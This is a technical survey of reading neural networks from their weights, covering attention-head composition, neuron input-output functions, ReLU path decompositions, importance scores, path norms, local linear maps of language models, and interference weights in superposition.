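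The mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John" averages about 0.7. Removing the highest-scoring channel from a single inhibition head usually reduced this gap by 7% to 14%, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring channel in each inhibition head, the gap was 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only the channel with the largest singular value. So a channel's alignment with the mover head was a much better guide to its importance than its singular value.

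This channel conveys the position of the name to avoid. Replacing an inhibition head's output with different amounts of the channel's output direction made the mover avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. The same channels matter when the model has to say which item is missing from a list. Setting three of them to suit the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. This shows that the channels influence which item the model picks, though it isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing where the answer is.

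Merullo and colleagues started from one known inhibition channel and used the scores to pick out much of the rest of the circuit, though they had to judge by eye which heads stood out and already knew which ones to expect. They also found four new heads with strong connections to the mover. One attended to plausible objects of a verb, such as "pork" after "eat" but not after "drink". The researchers found this head from the weights but needed text to learn what it did, and their attempts to steer the mover through it gave inconsistent results.

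Splitting heads into channels didn't work for induction because no single channel stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because an inhibition head only has to indicate a position, which takes one number, while a previous-token head has to convey which of 50,000 tokens came before.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared the subspaces that heads write to and read from, without using singular values. Each head in the smallest GPT-2 writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream and reads from one of the same size. Their measure adds up the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between the two subspaces. It equals 64 if the subspaces are identical and averages 64 × 64 / 768, or about 5.3, if they are random.

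The strongest connections by this measure included several known ones, such as from an inhibition head to movers and from previous-token heads to induction heads, while many of the top pairs by composition score had no known role. The two measures ranked connections similarly over all pairs (correlations of 0.84 to 0.89), but among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting extreme pairs always weakens a correlation, but the choice of measure still largely determines which connections a researcher will examine. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that composition scores changed substantially when they put the weights into a simpler equivalent form, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

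Wang applied the composition score to every pair of components, including neurons, but compared each pair with its own random baseline. The smallest GPT-2 has about 630 million such pairs, and scoring them all took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits, which Wang hadn't used to build the map. One group of closely connected heads contained all five induction heads, and removing the group reduced the model's ability to copy from context by 94.7%. Wang also used the scores to find two dimensions of the residual stream that induction relies on. Deleting them reduced this ability by 82% to 96% in six models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

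However, between 70% and 89% of all pairs of heads were far from the random baseline, some above it and some below. A large difference from the baseline is therefore too common to show that a particular connection matters. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but researchers have to run the model to see which ones it uses.

### What heads do with facts and words

A head's value-output map can also reveal its function without reference to other heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, calculated this map for every head in six language models and checked it against lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals. They classified a head as implementing a relation if the right answer was among the highest-scoring tokens, usually the top 10 or 25, for at least 15% of the pairs.

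The researchers then ran the models on short texts, such as "This is a document about England", to see which tokens the heads actually promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the predicted and measured scores was 0.85 for capital cities. It was only 0.36 for the last letter of a word, but rose to 0.67 when the researchers made the heads attend only to the word. The map describes what a head does with a token it attends to, so it can predict the head's output poorly when the head attends to other tokens.

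As a stronger test, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads from Pythia 12B. The table shows the model's percentage of correct answers before and after the removal. The last two columns show how removing a relation's heads affected tasks involving other relations.

| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, all heads | Other tasks, without the relation's heads |
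|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83 | 79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 | 63 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91 | 74 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95 | 88 |

For capitals, the heads were necessary for the task and specific to it. For comparatives, removing them also considerably hurt performance on other tasks, which makes sense because many heads implement more than one relation. The method also found 25 heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that seem to copy names or supply capitals but had been missed by earlier studies of these tasks.

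Elhelo and Geva looked for functions that nobody had listed in advance. They took the tokens each head amplified most and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in how the head mapped them. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in two models, including a head that maps a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of the cases that people checked, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. The method worked less well for early layers, perhaps because they compute things that don't correspond to output tokens.

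Elhelo and Geva left out the query-key map, which determines when a head acts. *Rethinking Contextualization* includes it.

According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), a head passes information between two tokens when one matches the query side of a strong QᵀK channel, the other matches the key side of the same channel, and the source token also matches a strong OV channel. The leading singular vectors of QᵀK and OV then describe the head, and a language model can put that description into words.

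### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

A neuron in an MLP layer reads one or two directions of the residual stream and writes another, so its input and output weights can be compared directly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for every neuron in 12 language models. These models use gated neurons, which add

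Swish(g·x)(r·x) w

to the stream. Here x is the normalized stream, g and r are the two directions that the neuron reads, and w is the one it writes. Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens what it detects if r and w point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze counted a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a clear relationship. This threshold is demanding, since the cosine between two random directions in 3,000 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

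In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote to a direction similar or opposite to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached 50%. Most of these neurons strengthened the direction r, with g acting as a separate condition. In all 12 models, strengthening was typical of the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards weakening. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information about a concept and the later ones remove information that isn't needed for the prediction, but they didn't test this by removing neurons.

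The directions of a neuron's weights don't always predict its effect. In one example, judging by the cosines, a neuron in OLMo-7B should weaken the prediction "again". But when "again" was only weakly present, the gate's input was slightly negative, so Swish returned a small negative number and the neuron strengthened "again".

### What the products leave out

Composed maps give attention scores, but a head's attention also depends on the other tokens in the text, because softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. A token with a score of 5 gets about 60% of the attention if 100 other tokens score 0, but only 13% if 1,000 do. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the model on a text and fixing the attention patterns it produces. If the model has no MLP layers and normalization is fixed too, its output scores are then an exact linear function of the tokens.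 But the resulting map applies only to those attention patterns.

Normalization causes a similar difficulty because its divisor depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a factor that scales each route by an amount that varies with the input, which makes routes through different layers hard to compare.

In models that rotate queries and keys, a head has a different query-key map, QᵀR(Δ)K, for every distance Δ between tokens. Merullo and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to calculating query and key composition. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) instead analyses the whole family of maps, looking for properties that stay the same whenever Q and K change but the family does not.

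Studying one head at a time may be a mistake, because heads may share computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention matrices into simple pieces, ignoring the boundaries between heads, and most of the query and key pieces have some weight in every head. This is weak evidence of sharing, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there.

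The largest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. One composed map can show how strongly each token excites a neuron, directly or through an attention head, and another can show how the neuron's output affects later components. But the two maps can't be multiplied into one, because the effect of the nonlinear step between them depends on the input.

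## Following paths through units that switch on and off

In a network whose nonlinear steps are ReLUs, each ReLU multiplies its total by a gate, which is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Any particular input fixes the value of every gate, and the layers then act as ordinary matrices again.

### The output as a sum over paths

A path runs from one input to one output through one unit in each hidden layer. In a ReLU network without biases, every weight and gate along the path multiplies the number that started at the input. The output is the sum over all the paths p that lead to it:

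f(x) = Σ x_p v_p g_p(x).

Here x_p is the input at the start of the path, and v_p is the product of the path's weights. g_p(x) is the product of the path's gates, so it is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 if any unit is off. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, used this formula to study weight products and gates separately. Of the two, only the gates change from one input to another.

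A bias acts like a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, so each bias starts its own paths, which pass through the gates from its own unit onwards. In y = 3 ReLU(2x − 4) + 1, the path from x has a weight product of 6, the path from the hidden bias contributes −12 when the unit is on, and the output bias contributes 1. At x = 5 the unit is on and the output is 30 − 12 + 1 = 19. At x = 1 the unit is off, which blocks the first two paths and leaves an output of 1.

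Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change any path's weight product, because the factors c and 1/c cancel along every path through that unit. It doesn't change the gates either, and relabelling units only changes the order in which the paths are listed. Describing a network by its paths therefore avoids most of the harmless differences that a standard form has to remove.

The drawback is the number of paths. The digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 units has only about 334,000 weights but 784 × 256³, or about 13 billion, paths to each output. Researchers therefore rarely list paths one by one. Instead, they multiply the layers' matrices, which multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results for all paths between each input and output.

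### One linear map for each pattern of gates

If the gates stay fixed, the network is a linear map plus a constant. To find both for an input x:

1. Run the network on x and note which hidden units are on.
2. Take the first layer's weights and biases, and set the rows of the units that are off to zero. Call the resulting matrix M and the resulting list of biases c.
3. At the next layer, with weights W and biases b, replace M with WM and c with Wc + b. Then set the rows of the units that are off to zero.
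4. Continue to the output layer, where there are no gates to apply.

The output is then exactly Mx + c. M is also the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which standard software can calculate automatically.

The same M and c apply to every input that produces the same gates. These inputs form a region with flat sides, each lying on the fold of some unit. Inside the region, every hidden unit's total is also a linear function of the input. Dividing the absolute value of a unit's total by the length of its gradient gives the distance to that unit's fold, and the smallest of these distances is how far the input can move in any direction before a gate switches.

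A network can have a huge number of regions. Ten first-layer units with two inputs switch on or off at ten lines, which divide the plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 possible on-off patterns. But when a layer has at least as many inputs as units, every pattern can occur. The digit classifier's first layer alone could have 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77. Listing every region with its map would describe a network completely, but this is only practical for small networks.

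### An output that depends on both inputs

Ignoring the gates can give badly wrong answers even in a tiny network. Consider

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

which is the absolute difference between the two inputs. Call the first hidden unit A and the second B.

| Path | Product of weights | When the path is on |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to A to y | 1 | x1 is larger |
| x2 to A to y | −1 | x1 is larger |
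| x1 to B to y | −1 | x2 is larger |
| x2 to B to y | 1 | x2 is larger |

Adding the weight products for each input gives x1 a score of 1 − 1 = 0 and x2 a score of −1 + 1 = 0. By this measure neither input matters, although the output depends on both. With the gates included, the map is (1, −1) when x1 is larger and (−1, 1) when x2 is larger. The two paths from x1 cancel in the score even though they are never on together.

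Adding absolute values instead gives each input a score of 2. These scores show that both inputs are connected to the output, but not how the output depends on them. Changing the sign of B's outgoing weight changes the function to x1 − x2, but both scores are still 2.

It is possible to work out exactly what the signed score measures in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no hidden biases. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If R_i is the sum of the weight products from input i, it follows that

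f(x) − f(−x) = Σ R_i x_i.

The scores therefore describe only how the output changes when every input changes sign. They contain no information about the absolute difference, which stays the same when the signs change. For example, it is 2 for both (5, 3) and (−5, −3).

### Garson's and Olden's importance scores

Ecologists and other scientists have long used scores of this kind to judge which inputs matter in small networks with one hidden layer. In Garson's algorithm, from 1991, every hidden unit has the same amount of importance to divide among the inputs. If w_ih is the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and a_h is the unit's outgoing weight, the input's share is

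|w_ih a_h| / Σ_k |w_kh a_h|,

where k runs over all the inputs. An input's score is the sum of its shares. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which applies the method to forecasts of radon levels in an underground laboratory, gives this version of the formula.

In Garson's algorithm, the outgoing weight a_h appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If one hidden unit receives only x1 and has an outgoing weight of 100, and another receives only x2 and has an outgoing weight of 0.001, the algorithm gives the two inputs equal importance. The cancellation also explains why a simplified version from 2003, described in Dietl's master's thesis on explaining neural networks, could leave out the outgoing weight with no significant loss.

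Published descriptions of the algorithm vary. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, describe a version that adds up the absolute products before rescaling the totals. The outgoing weights don't cancel in that version, and x1 would get nearly all the importance. A Garson score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

The connection-weight method, often named after Julian Olden, uses the signed sum R_i. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested it against other methods common in ecology. An earlier comparison had used real data, for which nobody knew the true importance of each input. Olden and colleagues instead simulated data with relationships they had chosen, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for the connection-weight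 method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others, with Garson's algorithm last. Only the connection-weight method consistently ranked all the inputs correctly.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, also used simulated data but reached the opposite conclusion, that Garson's method was preferable in every sample. According to Dietl, Fischer objected to earlier comparisons partly because they used linear or nearly linear relationships. Giam and Olden replied the same year that they couldn't confirm Fischer's results. They also concluded that neither method is entirely faithful, partly because the results depend heavily on the biases.

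The choice of relationships could explain much of this disagreement. If the output rises or falls steadily with each input, R_i captures most of the function. If the relationship resembles an absolute difference, the signed products cancel and absolute products work better. Biases cause errors in both methods, because a unit with a large negative bias may never switch on, but both methods still count its weights in full.

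Olden's sum, unlike Garson's, can be calculated for any number of hidden layers, according to R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*. But *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) warns that scores based on weight products are unlikely to work well in deep networks, since a unit's outgoing weights don't matter while it is inactive. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero for every x, although its only path has a weight product of −1.

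Derivatives at real inputs avoid this error because they include the gates. Pizarroso and colleagues calculate the derivative for every example in a dataset and report its mean, standard deviation and root mean square. For the absolute difference, if each input is larger in half of the examples, the mean derivative for x1 is 0 but the standard deviation is 1. The standard deviation shows that x1 affects the output, in a direction that changes between examples.

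Multiplying each derivative by its input splits the output into one contribution from each input. With inputs of 5 and 3, the absolute difference of 2 splits into 5 from x1 and −3 from x2. In a network without biases, each contribution is the part of the gated path sum that starts at that input, so the contributions always add up to the output. Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that the method implicitly compares the input with zero, which may not be a sensible baseline. Inputs of 105 and 103 also give an output of 2, but the contributions are 105 and −103.

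### Path norms and what they bound

Absolute products are better for bounding a network's behaviour than for ranking its inputs. The simplest path norm is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding the products for all paths. Since a gate can only keep a path or remove it, changing every input by at most ε changes the output by at most ε times the path norm. The absolute-difference network has a path norm of 4, but its output can change by at most 2ε. The bound is twice as large as necessary because it allows for both hidden units being on at once.

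The path norm of a network without biases is the output the network gives when every weight is replaced with its absolute value, the gates are removed and every input is set to 1. Calculating it takes no more work than an ordinary run of the network.

A common alternative is to multiply the largest singular values of all the layers, but this ignores whether successive layers amplify the same directions. For example, the largest singular values of diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) multiply to 100. With a ReLU between these two layers, each output has only one path with a nonzero product, 10 × 0.1 or 0.1 × 10, so its path norm is 1, which is also its steepest slope.

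Path norms also appear in generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a network can be expected to perform on new data than on its training data. These bounds typically grow in proportion to the path norm and shrink with the square root of the number of training examples. Lakshminarayanan and Singh note that Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) had earlier based a version of gradient descent on path norms. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and max pooling (a step that keeps the largest of several values). Its bounds match or improve on the best earlier ones based on path norms. Gonon and colleagues also evaluated the sharpest known bounds for ResNets trained on ImageNet, to test how useful such bounds are in practice.

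Path norms are likely to be large because they ignore cancellation between paths. Suppose each layer has 256 units with 256 inputs each, and the weights are random and scaled so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The absolute values of a unit's incoming weights then add up to about 18. After ten such layers, the path norm of a single unit is about 18^10, or more than three trillion, while the unit's actual output is no larger than a typical input because the positive and negative path products nearly cancel.

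### Residual networks as collections of paths

In a residual network such as a ResNet, a signal can go through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2^n routes. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) proposed viewing these networks as collections of routes of different lengths. A 110-layer network with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion routes, very few of which are as long as the network is deep. Each block is on half of the routes, so a route passes through 27 blocks on average, and more than 95% pass through between 19 and 35.

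This view predicts that residual networks should tolerate deletions better than ordinary networks, because deleting a layer from an ordinary network breaks every path, while deleting one block from a residual network leaves half of the paths intact. The researchers found that deleting almost any single layer from VGG, an image network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting single blocks from a residual network usually had little effect, and deleting more of them raised the error gradually. They also found that most of the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights, came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks, which make up less than 1% of all paths. As *On residual network depth* (2025) explains, this could be why very deep residual networks are trainable at all, since the gradient doesn't have to pass through every layer.

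The routes are not separate networks, however. If the first block computes F1 and the second computes F2, the output is

x + F1(x) + F2(x + F1(x)).

Splitting the last term into F2(x) and F2(F1(x)) would be correct only if F2 were linear. The split is exact once the gates are fixed, but the gates in the second block depend on the first block's output. Deleting a block therefore removes some routes and may also open or close gates along the remaining routes. The deletion results show that these changes were usually small, perhaps partly because some blocks were nearly redundant, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggested.

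*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compared shallow networks with many parallel branches to a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with about 1.7 million weights in each. A 14-layer network with ten branches per block had an error rate of 6.42%, against 6.37% for the 110-layer network. An 8-layer network with 23 branches per block had an error rate of 7.37%. So a network doesn't need long routes to reach an error rate of about 6.4%. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained 110-layer network makes much use of its long routes.

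### How much of the function is in the gates

Since the output depends on both weight products and gates, either could contain most of what a network learns. Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated the two with a pair of networks that had the same layout. The first network supplies only the gates, and the second uses those gates with its own weights to calculate the output. They froze the first network, either at random weights or at the weights of a trained ReLU network, and then trained the second from random weights.

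The table gives the test accuracies. SGD and Adam are two training methods, and "averaging" means averaging each filter's output over the whole image. The last column shows how much of the gap between random gates and an ordinary ReLU network the trained gates closed.

| Task and network | Random gates | Trained gates | Ordinary ReLU network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 63% |
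| Digits, Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 without averaging, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 without averaging, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 with averaging, SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 with averaging, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that the gates store almost all the useful information. The last two rows support this well, but the third doesn't, since the trained gates closed only half of the gap. Random gates also gave most of the accuracy in every case. In another run with averaging and Adam, gates taken after 10 passes through the data gave 72% accuracy, and gates taken after 60 passes about matched the ordinary network.

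As with training after a shuffle, the second network also learned from the correct labels, so these figures don't show that the gates alone contain the function. Networks with identical gates for every input can compute different functions. In the absolute-difference network, the gates indicate only which input is larger. If the gates stayed the same but unit A passed on x1 and unit B passed on x2, the network would output the larger input instead of the absolute difference.

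The gates determine which examples a network treats as similar during training. In a fully connected network, the number of paths from one input that are on for both of two examples equals the number of units on for both in each layer, multiplied across the layers. If 64 of 128 units are on for both examples in each of four layers, the examples share 64⁴ paths from each input, or one sixteenth of the total. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that, when the gates are fixed and the layers are very wide, training depends on the examples only through this count multiplied by their dot product. Researchers can therefore study the effect of billions of paths without listing them.

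### Exact linear maps of language models

Language models rarely use plain ReLUs, but researchers can freeze the models' nonlinear steps in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues did this for attention patterns in models without MLP layers. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extended the method to complete models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion weights.

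Golden runs a model on a text and then treats three things as constants: the divisor in each normalization step, the attention each token pays to the others, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP neuron. For a gated neuron, which multiplies Swish(g·x) by r·x, the first factor becomes a fixed number and only r·x still varies. Everything left is linear. The final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, is then

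y = Σ J_i x_i,

where x_i is the embedding of the i-th token and J_i is a matrix that depends on the whole text. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The sum reproduced the model's own vector with a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic.

In a ReLU network, the frozen map is also the derivative, so it stays exact until a gate switches. Golden's map is exact only for the text that produced it. A unit that computes x × x shows the difference. At x = 3, freezing the first factor gives the map "multiply by 3", which correctly returns 9. At x = 3.1, the frozen map returns 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. The ordinary derivative at x = 3 is 6, which predicts the increase well (0.6 instead of 0.61), but multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the correct output. So a map can reproduce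 an output exactly and still predict poorly how that output would change if the input changed.

Different maps can also reproduce the same output exactly while crediting different inputs. If a unit multiplies one input of 3 by another of 4, freezing the second gives the map (4, 0), which credits the whole output of 12 to the first input. Freezing the first gives (0, 3), which credits it all to the second. For any nonzero input vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) turns x into y exactly, whatever the network does. The tiny error of Golden's map therefore only confirms that the calculation is correct, although the map is more informative than this matrix because it comes from the model's weights.

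The map's singular vectors provide evidence that it is useful. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden found that a few channels accounted for most of each matrix. Their output directions often corresponded to plausible next words, such as "most" and "one". Their input directions often corresponded to words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some words that had no clear connection to it. In several models, the output directions also included words related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which the text doesn't mention. These directions suggest what the model uses to make this prediction, but adding a single word to the text changes the matrices, so they have to be recalculated.

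## Separating real connections from interference

Unlike Golden's maps, a description that holds for all texts must come from the weights alone, and its parts must keep the same meaning from one text to the next. Single neurons often mix several meanings, so many researchers work instead with features, which are directions in a network's activations that represent a property of the input, such as being written in French. They can calculate the connection between any two features by multiplying weights, but the product can be large even if training never favoured that connection.

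### Three features in two dimensions

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a residual stream with only two dimensions has to hold three features: French, computer code and sport. Directions 120 degrees apart keep them as separate as possible:

- French: (1, 0)
- code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sport: (−0.5, −0.87)

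A French text puts (1, 0) into the stream. The dot product with each direction is 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three readings are correct. If a text contains both French and code, the stream holds (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both active features then read at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

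The nonlinear step matters a great deal for separating features that share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but any purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Overlap also affects the connections between features and outputs. Suppose code should lower the score of "Dear" as the next word by 6, while French and sport should leave it unchanged. No set of weights can do this, because the three directions add up to zero, so their connections to any output must add up to zero too. Output weights of (3, −5.2) give the required −6 for code, but they also give +3 each for French and sport.

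The connection from French to "Dear" is only a side effect of the one from code and had no benefit in training, but anyone reading these weights would conclude that French promotes "Dear". The connection may do little harm, because other parts of the network can make "Dear" very unlikely in French text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls such a connection an interference weight, meaning one that passes through the crowded residual stream and is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

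### Connections between learned features

In a real network, researchers have to find the features first. Sparse autoencoders can find feature directions, but they don't show how an MLP layer's nonlinearity turns some features into others. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a wide layer that predicts the MLP's output from its input using only a few active units at a time. Each unit serves as a feature, with an encoder direction that it reads from the input and a decoder direction that it writes to the output.

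If d is the decoder direction of one feature and e is the encoder direction of a feature in a later layer, the virtual weight between them is e·d. When the first feature has activation z, it adds z(e·d) to the later feature's pre-activation, ignoring normalization. For example, a virtual weight of 0.8 contributes 4 when z is 5 and nothing when z is 0. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) analysed circuits by separating z, which depends on the model's input, from e·d, which doesn't.

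Attribution graphs use both factors to describe what happens on a single prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns, its normalization divisors and the active transcoder features.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoders, keep the recorded attention and divisors fixed, and add a correction for each transcoder's errors.
3. Connect the active features, and weight each connection by the source's activation times the virtual weight.

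With the corrections, the replacement reproduces the model's activations on that prompt exactly. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when transcoder outputs completely replaced the activations, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. This test used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to their own layer and every later one.

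An attribution graph leaves out connections between features that are not active on the prompt, which removes much of the interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights linked features that were never active together across millions of tokens. However, researchers must build a new graph for each prompt. They can average the attributions over many texts to get one score per connection, but then they need a way to check whether the high-scoring connections are real.

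### A toy model with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks for which they knew the right connections in advance. Their first network had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the weights from each feature to its own copy were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between runs.

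Real and interference weights were too easy to tell apart in this network, so the researchers built a harder one. Its target was

y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1),

where A is a matrix with 128 rows and 128 columns. They divided the features into eight groups of 16 and allowed connections only within a group, where about 10% of the entries were nonzero. That makes roughly 200 real connections. The network had to approximate this function through only 16 dimensions:

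h = W_down x, followed by ŷ = ReLU(W_up h + b).

Multiplying the two matrices gives U = W_up W_down, which contains a virtual weight for each of the 16,384 pairs of input and output features. These come from only 4,096 trained weights, so they can't all vary independently. Many of the interference weights were as large as real ones, so no cutoff on size could separate the two.

Olah and colleagues considered two ways to define interference: comparing each virtual weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have, or removing a weight and checking whether the loss rises. Part of a weight can be interference under the first definition, while the second classifies each weight as a whole.

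Both take a lot of computation to apply, since 10 million features have 100 trillion pairs. The researchers therefore tested four scores that take less: a weight's size, its average contribution to active targets, a version of that average that counts strongly active targets more, and how often its two features are active together. None cleanly identified every weight whose removal raised the loss. The results were more promising when the researchers measured the share of the total benefit that the selected weights provided, because missing a nearly useless weight barely lowers that share. They describe all these findings as preliminary.

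### Learning which weights to keep

Testing weights by removing them one at a time can mislead. Suppose two interference weights push the same output by +3 and −3 and are always active together. Removing either one hurts the network, so both look useful, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid this problem by learning a ranking of all the weights together. Each weight has a score, which starts at zero, and training repeats three steps:

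1. Pick a random number k of weights to keep.
2. Turn the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger multipliers for higher scores.
3. Multiply the weights by these multipliers, run the network, and adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

Because k keeps changing, the same scores have to work for small and large selections. Each larger selection contains the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after Russian nesting dolls.

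Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on their own version of the harder toy model, in which they froze W_down at its random starting values because this reproduced the original results most reliably. Matryoshka attribution and an existing gradient-based method did far better than the four scores that take little compute. The gradient method was best at recovering the known connections in A. But when the researchers kept only the top-ranked weights and removed the rest, Matryoshka attribution gave the best results. Some of its reduced networks had a lower loss than the full one because it had ranked harmful weights at the bottom.

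They also applied the method to larger models, scoring whole rows of the weight matrices. About 0.1% of the weight changes from fine-tuning on narrow topics or styles recovered nearly all the improvement on held-out examples. That test involved a model's ordinary weights, so it doesn't show that the method can remove interference from the virtual weights of a language model.

### Interference in a tiny language model

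In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model had 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and no normalization or biases. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer and calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that pass through attention. That is more than a hundred virtual weights for each original weight.

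For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight connects an input token directly to an output score, so a badly fitted transcoder can't explain it.

The researchers gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

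½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. This approximates the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For example, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.01% scores 0.00045 when its source is active at strength 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.105, over 200 times as much.

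Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. Removing the weight of 1 in this example raises the loss by 0.79 when the favoured token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when any other token does, so the weight is helpful only if the favoured token comes next more than 21% of the time. Because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, finding the sign of the average takes a lot of text. The researchers measured effectiveness for all the weights using 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness for only a sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

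They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Sometimes the largest weights were the right ones to read, as with a feature for Chinese text that promoted pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words promoted Arabic script, which was useless or harmful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T".

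Another feature was active on newlines in computer code. Attention excited it on both newlines and other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens kept it inactive on them. These negative weights stood out in the effectiveness scores. The feature's direct weight from the newline token was only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but these were uninformative because the direct position signal and the one arriving through attention nearly cancelled.

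The most effective weights were almost all helpful. In every family of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, though, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the least effective weights. The full model's loss was 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the tokens would give a loss of 8.32.

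| Virtual weights kept | Number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

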